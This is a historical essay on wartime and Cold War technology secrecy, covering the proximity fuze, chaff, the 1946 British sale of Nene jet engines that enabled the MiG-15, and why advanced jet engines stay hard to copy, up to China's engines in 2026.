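British researchers designed a fuze of this kind in 1940, and the Tizard Mission took the circuits to the United States. Merle Tuve, the physicist who led the American work on shells, thought the ideas were simple and well known everywhere. The hard part was building glass radio tubes that could survive being fired from a gun, which subjected them to up to 20,000 times the force of gravity and spun them at nearly 30,000 turns a minute. His group adapted miniature tubes made for hearing aids.

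In August 1942 the cruiser USS *Cleveland* tested proximity-fuzed shells against radio-controlled aircraft. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the ship destroyed three with five shells, and the squadron supplying the targets, which had never had an aircraft hit before, refused to send more. On 5 January 1943 another cruiser, USS *Helena*, used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese dive bomber south of Guadalcanal.

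### Only over water

Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, had not wanted his country to develop the fuze. Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* reports that he and other air generals feared an enemy would copy it or find the right frequency to jam it. Allen writes for the Warfare History Network that the British and American service chiefs, who directed the war jointly, responded by banning the fuze wherever an enemy might recover one and work out how it was made. Warships could fire it because unexploded shells sank.

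In the summer of 1944 Germany began sending flying bombs, small pilotless aircraft, against London. The British put most of their heavy guns in a narrow strip along the coast, where failed shells would fall into the sea and the gunners could therefore use the fuze without breaking the rule. The share of flying bombs they destroyed rose from 17% to 74% during the campaign. The fuze, new radar and automatic gun-aiming equipment all contributed to this rise. Ross (2013), in *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, adds that the Allies later used the fuze at Antwerp, where the guns were on land but behind Allied lines.

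Armies wanted the fuze for use against ground troops, because a shell that explodes a few metres above the ground sends fragments down onto soldiers who are lying flat or sheltering in trenches. General Eisenhower demanded permission to use it, and his artillery fired about 200,000 of the shells during the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. The fuze's release for this use came 23 months after *Helena*'s first success with it.

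German troops collected fragments of the shells in the Ardennes. Invention & Technology reports that German engineers could not piece the fuze together before the war ended, less than five months later. They had been trying to build one since at least 1939 and had worked on 30 or more designs, none of which reached the forces. With a complete American fuze, they would have known which approach to follow.

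The fuze would also have been hard to mass-produce. The United States spent about a billion dollars on more than 22 million fuzes, and by 1944 producing them occupied a large part of its electronics industry. The price of each fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945. German industry, which could not find enough tubes and instruments for its magnetrons, would have struggled to produce even a small fraction of that number.

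Even so, Arnold had good reason to worry, because the Allies had far more bombers over Germany than Germany had over Britain. Before chaff, Bomber Command lost 4.7 aircraft in every 100 it sent out, and the Air Staff blamed guns for about 1.4 of them. Suppose that a copied fuze had made the German guns three times as effective, which is cautious beside one American estimate of a sevenfold gain for naval guns. Losses would have been:

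3.3 + (3 × 1.4) = 7.5 aircraft in every 100

A British bomber crew had to fly 30 operations to complete a tour. At a loss rate of 4.7%, about 24 crews in 100 would finish (0.953³⁰). At 7.5%, a rate Bomber Command could not have sustained for long, only about 10 would (0.925³⁰).

Restricting the fuze to use over water could not protect it from spies. In the mid-1940s Julius Rosenberg, the brother-in-law of the Los Alamos spy David Greenglass, stole a working fuze from his employer, a defence contractor, and passed it to Soviet intelligence. The stolen fuze was not the type made for anti-aircraft shells, which was the most valuable.

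### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that a device brings its user a benefit of *b* a month for the *H* months left in a war. The enemy copies it after *T* months and from then on does *c* of damage a month with the copy. Using the device at once is better than never using it if:

**bH > c(H − T)**

Take a benefit of 2 a month, damage of 3 a month and a war with 24 months to run. The total benefit is 2 × 24 = 48. The result depends on how quickly the enemy can copy:

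- copying takes 6 months: damage of 3 × 18 = 54, so hold the device back
- copying takes 9 months: damage of 3 × 15 = 45, so use it

The two sides balance when copying takes 8 months. If the damage falls to 1 a month, it totals only 18 even when copying takes 6 months, and the user should start at once. Whenever *c* is smaller than *b*, the user comes out ahead even if the enemy has a copy on the first day.

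There was a similar fall in *c* for chaff between 1942 and 1943. In June 1943 the Air Ministry cut its estimate of the number of long-range bombers that Germany could keep sending to Britain from 20–25 to 10–15. Bomber Command could send more than 700 in one night. Portal estimated that chaff would have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones, which made Britain's gain about 14 times its loss.

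Comparing numbers of aircraft leaves out the people being bombed, who were Morrison's concern. Germany might also have moved bombers from other fronts if chaff had made raids on Britain safer, as it had moved some from Sicily in 1942. But these effects would have had to be very large to outweigh a ratio of 14 to 1.

The Allies had much more to fear from a German proximity fuze than from German chaff, because chaff helps the side with more bombers and the fuze helps the side shooting at them. They were still cautious about both.

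The formula compares using a device now with never using it, and leaves out the option of using it later. When *c* is larger than *b*, the best plan is to wait until the enemy no longer has time to make a copy. In the example with a 6-month copying time, the user would wait 18 months and then gain 2 × 6 = 12 without suffering any damage. With a 9-month copying time, waiting gives 18, compared with 3 for starting at once. The release of the fuze to the armies in December 1944 left Germany too little time to copy it, although nobody knew then that Germany would surrender in May.

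The benefit also varies. Chaff worked best on its first night, before the Germans had adjusted. The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied when to use a resource that its owner may lose by revealing it, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. In his model, the owner should wait until the stakes exceed a set threshold.

### When the enemy already knows

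Waiting makes sense only if the secret lasts. Axelrod (2014), extending the model to computer attacks, warns that the enemy may discover a double agent who is held back too long, making him useless when he is needed. He calls the time an unused resource is likely to stay undiscovered its "persistence". In *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, Axelrod explains that flaws in common software can be very persistent, since some web browsers have contained them for months or years before anyone noticed. Chaff had little persistence because engineers in several countries had thought of it independently. An AI laboratory that keeps a model unreleased also risks a rival finding the same method.

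From October 1942 British intelligence believed that Germany understood chaff. If an enemy already has a device, the copying time is close to zero, so secrecy no longer matters and the condition becomes *b* > *c*. British restraint could still have been useful if it caused German restraint, and fear of retaliation seems to have held the Germans back. But if so, both sides would start using chaff at about the same time, which favoured the side with more bombers.

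By this test, Britain had good reason to wait in May 1942, while German bombers were burning its towns. That reason had largely gone by the end of July, when Germany had lost nearly 70 aircraft in the raids and the raids were ending. British crews flew over Germany without chaff for another 12 months.

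## Jet engines from wartime rivals to the sale of the Nene and the MiG-15

Engineers in Britain and Germany invented the jet engine separately. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied to patent his design in January 1930. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, the air force was impressed enough to send him to Cambridge University for two years. Hans von Ohain began work on his engine a few years later, as a physics student at Göttingen, and had no contact with Whittle. Both had engines running on the ground in 1937, and von Ohain's flew in August 1939, 21 months before Whittle's.

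Neither man needed a new scientific principle. Harrison (2004), in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, explains that the theory of the gas turbine followed naturally from the steam turbines in power stations and ships. Putting a gas turbine in an aircraft required much better metals, fuels and controls than anyone had, and nobody knew before the first flights whether it would work.

Germany kept its first jet flight secret, so the flight did not end other countries' doubts about the turbojet as Hiroshima later ended doubts about the atomic bomb. In June 1940, ten months after the Heinkel flew, the US National Academy of Sciences announced that a turbojet was technically infeasible. Whittle wrote on a copy of the passage, "Good thing I was too stupid to know this." Arkhip Lyulka, the leading Soviet turbojet designer, recalled that people in his country doubted the idea until the end of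 1943. Harrison warns that inventors may have exaggerated such resistance to improve their reputations. He also finds that engineers in each country kept faith in the turbojet partly because they believed foreign rivals were working on it at least as hard.

The United States got its first jet engine from Britain, which shared Whittle's design in 1941. General Electric built its own version in six months, according to HistoryNet. The first American jet aircraft flew in October 1942, 28 months after the Academy had called the engine infeasible. *History In The Making* (Woolley, 2019), a General Electric company history, admits that American engines were still far behind British ones when Whittle visited New York in June 1942.

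Germany had lost its lead by the time jets entered combat. Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it’s time to clear the snow!*, from Canada's national science museums, reports that Rolls-Royce began making Whittle's engine in small numbers in late 1943. The first British jet squadron went into action in July 1944, the same month as the German Messerschmitt 262.

### Why German engines wore out

Germany built about 6,500 of its main jet engine, the Junkers Jumo 004, but each one lasted only a short time. *Klimov* (Sukhanovsky, 2012), a Russian biography of the engine designer Vladimir Klimov, attributes this to the turbine blades, which slowly stretched because they worked at more than 700°C while the spin of the wheel pulled on them with a force of over 2.5 tonnes per square centimetre. Once the blades had grown too long, mechanics had to replace the engine.

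Nickel and chromium make steel more resistant to heat, and Germany was short of both. The first Jumo blades were 30% nickel and 15% chromium. Junkers later changed the alloy and made the blades hollow so that air could cool them. The company made the combustion chambers from ordinary steel coated with aluminium, and they gradually warped. Sukhanovsky writes that the engine's life had reached 100 hours by early 1944, but on Soviet test stands most of the captured engines ran without trouble for only about 50 hours.

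A short life multiplies the number of engines an air force needs. The Messerschmitt 262 had two, so with a life of 50 hours, 1,000 hours of flying would use up:

2 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 40 engines

With a life of 200 hours, which later Soviet engines reached, it would use up only 10. German engineers also had to keep the turbine cooler than they wanted, which limited the engine's power. The Jumo produced about 900 kilograms of thrust, a push equal to that weight. The Rolls-Royce Nene, which first ran in October 1944, produced 2,270 kilograms and weighed about the same as the Jumo.

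### Soviet engines in 1946

The Soviet Union ended the war with no jet engine of its own in production, but it had captured many German ones. In the summer of 1945 Klimov sent an engineer, Gurgen Avanesov, to Europe in air force uniform to look for jet engines. In a Czech forest Avanesov found 35 to 40 Jumo engines, still in their factory crates. He took about ten of the best and had soldiers blow up the rest, because the area was about to pass to the Americans. The aircraft ministry had 39 German engines in all, 19 of them in good condition.

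Klimov's engineers measured the parts of a Jumo and had drawings of the whole engine in less than a month. They could not measure the tolerances, such as how much space to leave between the blades and the casing, and making the copies took longer. The first copies left the factory on 30 September 1945 and contained some German parts. The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* reports that by early 1946 the Soviet Union had two jet fighters with German-type engines, the Yak-15 and the MiG-9. Neither had enough thrust to match the fighters the West was developing.

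Soviet designers already had experience with jet engines. Harrison counts 18 major Soviet projects in jet and rocket propulsion for aircraft between 1932 and 1946, and in April 1941 Lyulka had patented an early form of the engine that modern airliners use. But Lyulka had chosen an axial compressor, which squeezes the air through many rows of small blades. It is slimmer and more efficient than a centrifugal compressor, which flings the air outwards from a single wheel, but it is harder to design because all the rows have to work together. Lyulka needed a long time to make his run steadily. The Soviet Union also brought in German engine specialists, who arrived at a plant on the Volga in November 1946, according to Sobolev and Khazanov's *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*.

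The Soviet aircraft ministry planned for its engineers to learn first from the German engines, then from British ones, and then to develop more powerful designs of their own with three to eight tonnes of thrust. The British engines, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, were easier to copy because they had centrifugal compressors.

### Who approved the sale

In the spring of 1946, Moscow sent Britain an order for 20 Nene and Derwent engines without enquiring informally first. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* adds that the order came with a warning that a refusal could further damage relations and end Britain's hopes of buying badly needed Soviet timber. The Soviets also asked for the right to manufacture the engines.

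Clement Attlee's government disagreed about the sale. Stafford Cripps, who was responsible for exports as president of the Board of Trade, pressed for it because Britain led the world in jet engines and could earn a lot from them. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, who exclaimed "How mad we are!" at one meeting, warned that the Soviets might produce copies in as little as three to five years.

Accounts of the air force's view differ. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Air Ministry told Attlee it was not worried about selling its best aircraft abroad, because Rolls-Royce was confident it could "keep several steps ahead of any country" that bought an engine. Sukhanovsky, drawing on an American historian, writes that the head of the air force was appalled at the thought of his squadrons facing Soviet jets built with British technology.

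Attlee compromised by allowing the Soviets to buy engines but not the Meteor and Vampire jet fighters, which they also wanted. On 26 September 1946 he wrote that he saw no reason to refuse the engines, since a refusal would only cause worry and suspicion. The government had already decided in July to class the manufacturing rights for all jet engines as secret, so the Soviets did not get those either.

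The government gave a more routine reason in public. In December 1948 a junior minister told Parliament that the Nene was on the "Open" list of equipment and that refusing the sale would have gone against general export policy, according to Hansard (1948), the official record of debates. By November 1948 Britain had supplied 174 jet engines to six countries outside its new alliance with its European neighbours: the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina (Hansard, 1948).

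### What the Soviets bought

The Soviet Union received 55 engines, 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1949). Rolls-Royce signed contracts in August 1946 and March 1947 and finished delivery by January 1948 (Hansard, 1948). The first contract came before official permission. The minister of supply told Parliament that the company received permission in September 1946 to sell ten Nenes and the following March to sell another 15 (Hansard, 1948).

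The sale was an ordinary commercial one. Harold Wilson, who had succeeded Cripps at the Board of Trade, denied that the engines were part of an exchange for Soviet grain and said they were not in the trade agreement of December 1947 (Hansard, 1948).

Sukhanovsky writes that the Soviet delegation wanted only three engines and a licence to make more, but Rolls-Royce insisted on a much larger order. He is vague about whether the delegation got a licence, but British ministers were clear that it did not. A 1947 note by Dreier, an American official, shows that Argentina did get a licence to manufacture Derwents when Britain sold it three of them.

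It is also unclear which documents came with the engines. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that the Soviet Union received the engines' technical documentation, whereas British ministers said the drawings and manufacturing data stayed secret. Both could be right if the museum means handbooks, which explain how to run and repair an engine but not how to make one.

American objections came too late to stop the contracts. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the British ambassador that the sale was "not only unwise but unnecessary" and that another like it could affect other dealings between the two governments. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, complained that Britain had given its economy more weight than the military risks. Britain banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948, two months after the last delivery.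 The records do not show how much American pressure influenced the ban.

### Copying the Nene

The first engines reached a Moscow factory at the end of 1946. A team of designers took them apart, measured every piece and finished the drawings in two months. The engineers used up six Nenes on measurements, metal analysis and long test runs. When Klimov's designers suggested improvements, he told them to change nothing until they had learned to make an exact copy. Asked later how the Soviet version differed from the original, he said that its nameplate read "RD-45" instead of "Nene".

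Even an exact copy required judgement. The engineers had to convert British inches to metric sizes and then decide how tightly the parts should fit. A loose fit lost power, and a tight one caused breakdowns. Klimov's team had practised on the Jumo, so the German engines helped even though they were nearly obsolete. Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot who had trained at one of the factories, recalled that the hardest part was the alloy for the turbine blades. (Metals and blades later became a much bigger obstacle to copying jet engines.)

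Klimov's bureau also developed a version called the VK-1, which was the same size and weight as an improved RD-45 but produced almost 20% more thrust. A second Moscow factory copied the Derwent as the RD-500.

The table gives the main dates, counting from the first deliveries in December 1946. The dates come from Sukhanovsky, Smithsonian magazine and a 1953 debate in Parliament.

| Event | Date | Months after first delivery |
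|---|---|---|
| Drawings of the Nene finished | early 1947 | about 3 |
| MiG-15 first flies, with a British-built Nene | 30 December 1947 | 12 |
| Soviet copies fitted in the first MiG-15s | mid-1948 | about 18 |
| VK-1 passes its official tests | early 1949 | about 26 |
| MiG-15 in fighter squadrons | by October 1949 | 34 |
| MiG-15 appears over Korea | November 1950 | 47 |

Bevin was the most worried member of the British government, but even his forecast of three to five years was too long. Like the forecasters in Washington, he underestimated how fast Soviet factories could work when the Soviet government gave them priority.

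The formula for a lead shows how much of the British lead came from the Soviets' late start. Rolls-Royce began to design the Nene in about May 1944 and first ran it five months later. The Soviets began their copy about 32 months after Rolls-Royce had started, and needed about 17 months to get copies into aircraft:

32 + 17 − 5 = 44 months

This slightly overstates the lead, because the copies must have run on a test stand before anyone fitted them in an aircraft. The main cause of the lead was again the Soviets' late start. Rolls-Royce had already built several engines and could design a new one in months, while the Soviets could not start their copy until they had a Nene to take apart.

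### Stories about the sale

The best-known story about the sale is that Stalin, on hearing of the plan to buy British engines, asked what kind of fool would sell his secrets. The aircraft designer Alexander Yakovlev and the aircraft minister reportedly replied, correctly, that the engines were no longer secret. Sukhanovsky repeats the story as fact. It appears to come from Yakovlev's memoirs, and he was at the meeting, so it is plausible, but no document from the time confirms it.

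In another story, a Soviet visitor to the Rolls-Royce factory collects metal shavings so that chemists at home can identify the alloy. In some versions the shavings stick to the soles of his shoes. In the version told by workers at Klimov's factory, he keeps dropping his handkerchief on them. Sukhanovsky says that these tales have no basis. The Soviets would have had little use for shavings anyway, since they were about to receive 55 complete engines and could analyse the blades.

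In a third story, Artem Mikoyan, whose design bureau built the MiG fighters, wins the engines in a game of billiards with the head of Rolls-Royce. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, retells it. Stepan Mikoyan, Artem's nephew, said his uncle had told it to him as a true event. Sukhanovsky rejects this story too. Even if they did play, the game could not have decided the sale, because Rolls-Royce needed an export licence that only the government could grant.

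### The MiG-15 over Korea

In March 1947 the Soviet government ordered Mikoyan's bureau to design a fighter around the Nene. The result, the MiG-15, went into mass production in March 1948, less than three months after its first flight. In May 1949 the government stopped production of two rival fighters powered by copied Derwents so that their factories could build MiG-15s. By 1950 the Soviet Union had hundreds of MiG-15s and was making more than 200 a month.

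When MiG-15s appeared over Korea in November 1950, they outclassed every American aircraft there. They were about 100 miles an hour faster than the F-80, an early American jet, and shot down or damaged B-29 bombers almost every time they got past the escorting fighters. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was a marked improvement on the Nene and "superior to any jet engine we have today". In November 1951 a British minister said that British experts had examined captured parts and concluded that the engines were copies of the Nene, some with more thrust (Hansard, 1951).

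The United States sent its newest fighter, the F-86 Sabre, which was a close match for the MiG-15. The Sabre was faster in level flight, while the MiG was better at high altitude and carried a heavier gun. Most historians think the MiG's gunsight was inadequate. The Spectator (1953) called the Sabre heavy and complicated compared with the MiG. Robinson Risner, an American pilot who shot down eight MiGs, told a Soviet pilot years later that the MiGs could escape by climbing, but that the Americans would beat them below 20,000 feet.

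The British engine gave the Soviets a fighter as good as the best American one. American pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, probably because they had better training and leadership. They did so while badly outnumbered. Risner once counted more than 120 MiGs during a single flight, when there were at most 75 Sabres in all of Korea.

### How much time the sale saved

British politicians argued for years about how much the sale had helped the Soviet Union. Their estimates varied with their party:

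- The Conservative MP Arthur Harvey said in 1950 that it had saved the Soviets 10 to 12 years of research, according to Sukhanovsky.
- Duncan Sandys, the Conservative minister of supply, put the saving at about two years, as Hansard (1953) records.
- The Labour MP Julian Snow said that representatives of the aircraft industry had told a parliamentary committee that Britain lost no technical secrets at all.

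Harvey's figure is far too high. Whittle took seven years to get from his first patent to a running engine, at a time when nobody knew whether a jet engine would work. The Soviets were already flying jet aircraft in 1946.

Sandys's deputy, A. R. W. Low, gave the most careful version of the government's estimate in the debate of June 1953, which is in Hansard (1953). He said that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and three years or less in 1949. On his figures, the Soviets would have matched the British engines of 1946 at these dates:

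- without the sale: 1946 + 5 = 1951
- with the sale: 1946 + 3 = 1949

Low was attacking the other party's decision, so he had a reason to exaggerate the damage. But his dates fit the Soviet record well, because the MiG-15 reached squadrons in 1949.

There is a good case that the sale was decisive. Low pointed out that the Soviets had an airframe ready for a fast fighter and chose the Nene because it was better than any other engine they had. If the MiG-15 had reached squadrons two years later, it would have arrived in October 1951, 16 months into the Korean War. Until then the Soviets would have had to rely on fighters with weaker engines, and American bombers could have flown over North Korea with much less danger. Smithsonian magazine calls it "certain" that the MiG could not have competed for control of the air without a British engine.

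The opposing case begins with what Soviet designers were doing before any Nene arrived. In the middle of 1946 Klimov's bureau began to design the VK-1 from a few magazine articles and one photograph of the Nene cut open lengthwise. The designers were already aiming for a third more thrust than the original. When they had examined the real engine, they revised the VK-1 before it went into production. Sukhanovsky says that a new type of engine normally takes five to seven years. From the middle of 1946, that would have brought a Soviet engine of this power in:

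1946.5 + 5 to 7 = mid-1951 to mid-1953

The VK-1 passed its tests in early 1949, so by this estimate the purchase saved two and a half to four and a half years. The lower figure is more likely, because the normal time applies to an original design, and Klimov's bureau was following one that already worked.

George Wigg, a Labour MP, defended the sale in the 1953 debate. Engineers had assured him that the real secret was the "know-how", which the Soviets could not get even from a complete engine. The copies show that the engineers were mostly wrong, perhaps because they did not know how much practice Klimov's factory had already had with the Jumo. Another Labour politician, Emanuel Shinwell, had argued in 1950 that the Soviets could have obtained all the information they needed from sources they already controlled. Low replied that they had not done so. Still, several countries were buying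 these engines and some were making them under licence, so a British refusal to sell would not have kept the Nene out of Soviet hands for ever.

Wigg also suggested that the sale might have distracted the Soviets from the German axial engines, which had more potential. Low said he had found no evidence of this. *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000), a study of the British engine trade, notes that Soviet bombers still lacked advanced axial engines in the early 1950s. But on May Day 1954 the Soviet Union flew large new jet bombers over Moscow. Their axial engines, developed without British or American help, looked more powerful than the best British ones. The sale therefore brought one generation of Soviet fighters forward by two years or a little more. Without it, the Soviets would probably have built engines as good as the Nene by about 1951.

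That saving is similar to the one or two years that spies probably saved the Soviets on the atomic bomb, though the Soviets had only descriptions of the bomb and could take the Nene apart. The time saved on the engine mattered so much because the Korean War began less than a year after the MiG-15 reached the squadrons. Rolls-Royce was also right that it could keep ahead in design, and by 1953 British manufacturers were giving up centrifugal engines like the Nene for better axial ones. But the Soviets had put their copy into mass production while many of the newer British engines were still in development. In March 1952 Reginald Bennett, a Conservative MP, told Parliament that the Soviet version of the Nene was better than any Rolls-Royce engine then in service with the Royal Air Force.

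## Why advanced jet engines stayed hard to copy

Soviet engineers had copies of the Nene in fighters about 18 months after the first engines arrived. China had far longer to study later engines, with access to Rolls-Royce designs from the 1970s and complete engines bought from Russia. Yet in 2011 its two best home-built fighters, the J-10 and J-11B, still relied on Russian engines (Saunders and Wiseman, *Buy, Build, or Steal*, 2011). The F-16, an American fighter of the same generation as the J-10, had entered service in 1979.

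Those Russian engines were turbofans, as are nearly all modern fighter and airliner engines. A fan at the front of a turbofan sends some of the air through the compressor, burner and turbine and the rest around them, which saves fuel. The principle is hardly more secret than that of Whittle's engine, but parts that can survive inside a turbofan are difficult to make.

### Blades in gas hotter than their melting point

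An engine gets more power from each kilogram of air if the gas entering the turbine is hotter. The blades of the wartime Jumo worked at a little over 700°C. In a modern engine the gas can be hotter than 1,600°C, while the nickel alloys in the blades melt at roughly 1,350°C. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor, still at several hundred degrees, flows through narrow passages inside them and out through tiny holes, forming a film over the surface. A ceramic coating a fraction of a millimetre thick keeps out more of the heat.

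Engineers describe how well a blade is cooled by a number between 0 and 1, its cooling effectiveness:

**metal temperature = gas temperature − effectiveness × (gas temperature − cooling air temperature)**

Suppose that the gas is at 1,600°C and the cooling air at 600°C. A small shortfall in effectiveness then makes the metal much hotter:

- effectiveness of 0.55: 1,600 − 0.55 × 1,000 = 1,050°C
- effectiveness of 0.49: 1,600 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 1,110°C

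By a common rule of thumb, a turbine blade lasts half as long for every 30°C or so that its temperature rises. A blade running 60°C hotter than another would last about a quarter as long, though the two might look identical.

Even cooled metal slowly stretches, as the Jumo's blades did. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them, so the best turbine blades are single crystals. To make one, workers pour molten alloy into a ceramic mould in a vacuum furnace, then lower the mould out of the heat at a few millimetres a minute so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow, but only one gets through a narrow spiral channel and fills the blade. A ceramic core leaves space for the cooling passages, and the workers dissolve it afterwards. A second crystal may form if the mould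 moves too fast, and even a slight shift in the core leaves one wall too thin.

Small differences in skill compound over so many steps. In a hypothetical process with 12 steps, any of which can ruin a blade, a factory that gets each step right 98% of the time ends up with 78% good blades (0.98¹²). At 90% per step, only 28% of the blades are good, so the factory has to cast almost three times as many to fill the same engine.

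### What a specimen does not show

A rival with a captured or purchased blade can cut it open, measure the cooling passages, analyse the alloy and use X-rays to show that it is a single crystal. None of this reveals how fast the makers lowered the mould, what the mould was made of, how they heat-treated the casting or how many blades they threw away. The rival has to work out the manufacturing process by experiment.

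Each experiment can also take a long time, because many faults appear only after long use. An airliner flies roughly 3,000 hours a year, so an engine that should run for 20,000 hours between overhauls needs almost seven years in service to prove it. Rare faults are harder still. Suppose that one occurs once in a million hours of running:

- 1,000 engines in service run for 3 million hours a year, so the fault appears about three times a year
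- 10 test engines run for 30,000 hours a year, so it appears about once in 33 years

A manufacturer with a large fleet can find and correct faults that a newcomer does not yet know exist.

Spies have therefore sought processes as well as designs. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, targeted a composite fan made by GE Aviation, part of the company that had learned to build jet engines from Whittle's design. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes the fan as one that no other company has been able to duplicate. Airlines around the world own engines with GE's composite fan blades, so a lack of specimens does not explain this. In January 2018, Xu asked a GE employee for "system specification, design process" information. The FBI had already taken over the employee's side of the correspondence,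 and with GE's help it sent Xu a two-page document. Belgian police arrested him that April when he came to meet the employee, and an American jury convicted him in November 2021.

Xu had been more successful in 2013, when he had an agent inside a French engine maker's Chinese plant put malware on a visiting French employee's computer, hoping to get into the company's network in France. Another American court sentenced Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, to two years in prison for conspiring to steal the company's trade secrets for China's benefit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*. The convictions establish what China wanted, but not how much its engineers learned from the thefts that succeeded.

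### The argument that imitation has become harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019, *International Security*) argues that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. Many scholars of international relations had assumed the opposite, because a follower can use the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and global trade and hacking make both easier.

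Gilli and Gilli attribute the difficulty of copying advanced jet engines to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. More parts mean many more ways for parts to interfere with one another, and tolerances have become tighter. In a turbofan, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. Gilli and Gilli conclude that a country now needs very specialised factories, laboratories and staff before it can use a stolen design. Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit and spread among thousands of people, so no single defector can pass it all on.

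Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, but it matched the design in three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when the United States was developing the F-22. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that Serbia had shot down in 1999. China's fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22.

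China struggled to build advanced fighter engines despite spending about $22 billion on developing them between 2010 and 2015. The engine meant for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later an anonymous source said engineers had still not found the main cause of its problems. Chinese-built engines on China's version of the Russian Su-27 fighter at one point reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flying, compared with 400 for the Russian original.

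Resuming production of an advanced aircraft can be expensive even for the country that developed it. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011. In 2017 the air force studied building another 194 and estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, equal to a quarter of the price of the new aircraft. The country had the drawings and much of the experience, but it no longer had a working production line.

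Some of Gilli and Gilli's other evidence is less convincing. They write that copying saved China only 14 to 20% of the cost of each aircraft, but their own prices, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, make the saving 16 to 30%. Their two cases also can't show how much of China's difficulty came from the aircraft's complexity and how much from China's starting point. Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies, whereas China in the 1990s had only built Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so a more advanced follower might have copied the F-22 faster.

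Robert Farley, a professor who debated the article with Gilli and Gilli, objected that China may be behind the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. They answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little when a few loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. This is a good reply about combat against the United States, but it does not help a country that has to face the J-20 with older aircraft. Michael Horowitz, whose views the article disputes, had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as civilian companies developed more of it. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in the same journal.

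The Soviet submarine programme points to a limit on the argument, because a country can sometimes buy the manufacturing precision it lacks. Gilli and Gilli note that the Soviet Union learned from spies how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba.

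### China's engines in 2026

China's main fighters now use Chinese-built engines. The WS-10, which once needed frequent overhauls, has replaced Russian engines in the J-20. 19FortyFive, a defence commentary site, dates the change to 2019. Gilli and Gilli believed that the first J-20s in service already had Chinese engines, but three of the four that flew at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 had Russian ones. China publicly showed the version with Chinese engines in 2021, according to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026).

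China had wanted the more powerful WS-15 engine for the J-20 from the beginning. The upgraded J-20A, which observers link to this engine, appeared over Beijing in 2025 and made its flying debut at Zhuhai in December 2026, as Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*. At the same show, the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China displayed a high-thrust fighter engine called Tianshan. Liang (2026) writes in *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*, a report in the state-run *Global Times*, that the engine has single-crystal turbine blades and is already in Chinese fighters. It is unclear how the Tianshan relates to the WS-15. The progress since 2018 is real, although both the manufacturer and the state media have reasons to exaggerate the engine's quality.

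The airliner engine, the CJ-1000A, is further behind. China's C919 airliner, which has carried passengers since May 2023, uses the LEAP-1C, made by a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. In 2025 the American government temporarily suspended exports of such engines to China, which showed how much the C919 depended on them. According to Yu (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, the CJ-1000A has passed most of its certification tests, which include icing, water ingestion and bird strikes, and industry sources expect approval in 2027 or 2028.

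Sources quoted in The Star's *China’s jet engine powers towards certification and test flights, sources say* (2026) call certification one step in a long process. Before the certified engine can enter airline service, regulators will have to re-examine the loads on the airframe, the airflow over the wing and the flight controls, because changing an airliner's engine counts as a major redesign. They will also check whether the factory can make every engine to the same standard. Airlines can find out how much fuel and maintenance the engine needs only after these checks.

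### The lead in years

The length of the lead depends on what we count. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021) compares the dates when similar fighters entered service. The first two rows below come from that comparison, and the other two are based on the same method, applied to engines.

| Milestone | Leader | China | Lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-generation fighter in service | F-16, 1979 | J-10, 2006 | 27 |
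| Stealth fighter in service | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 |
| Stealth fighter with the engine intended for it | F-22, 2005 | J-20A, about 2025 | about 20 |
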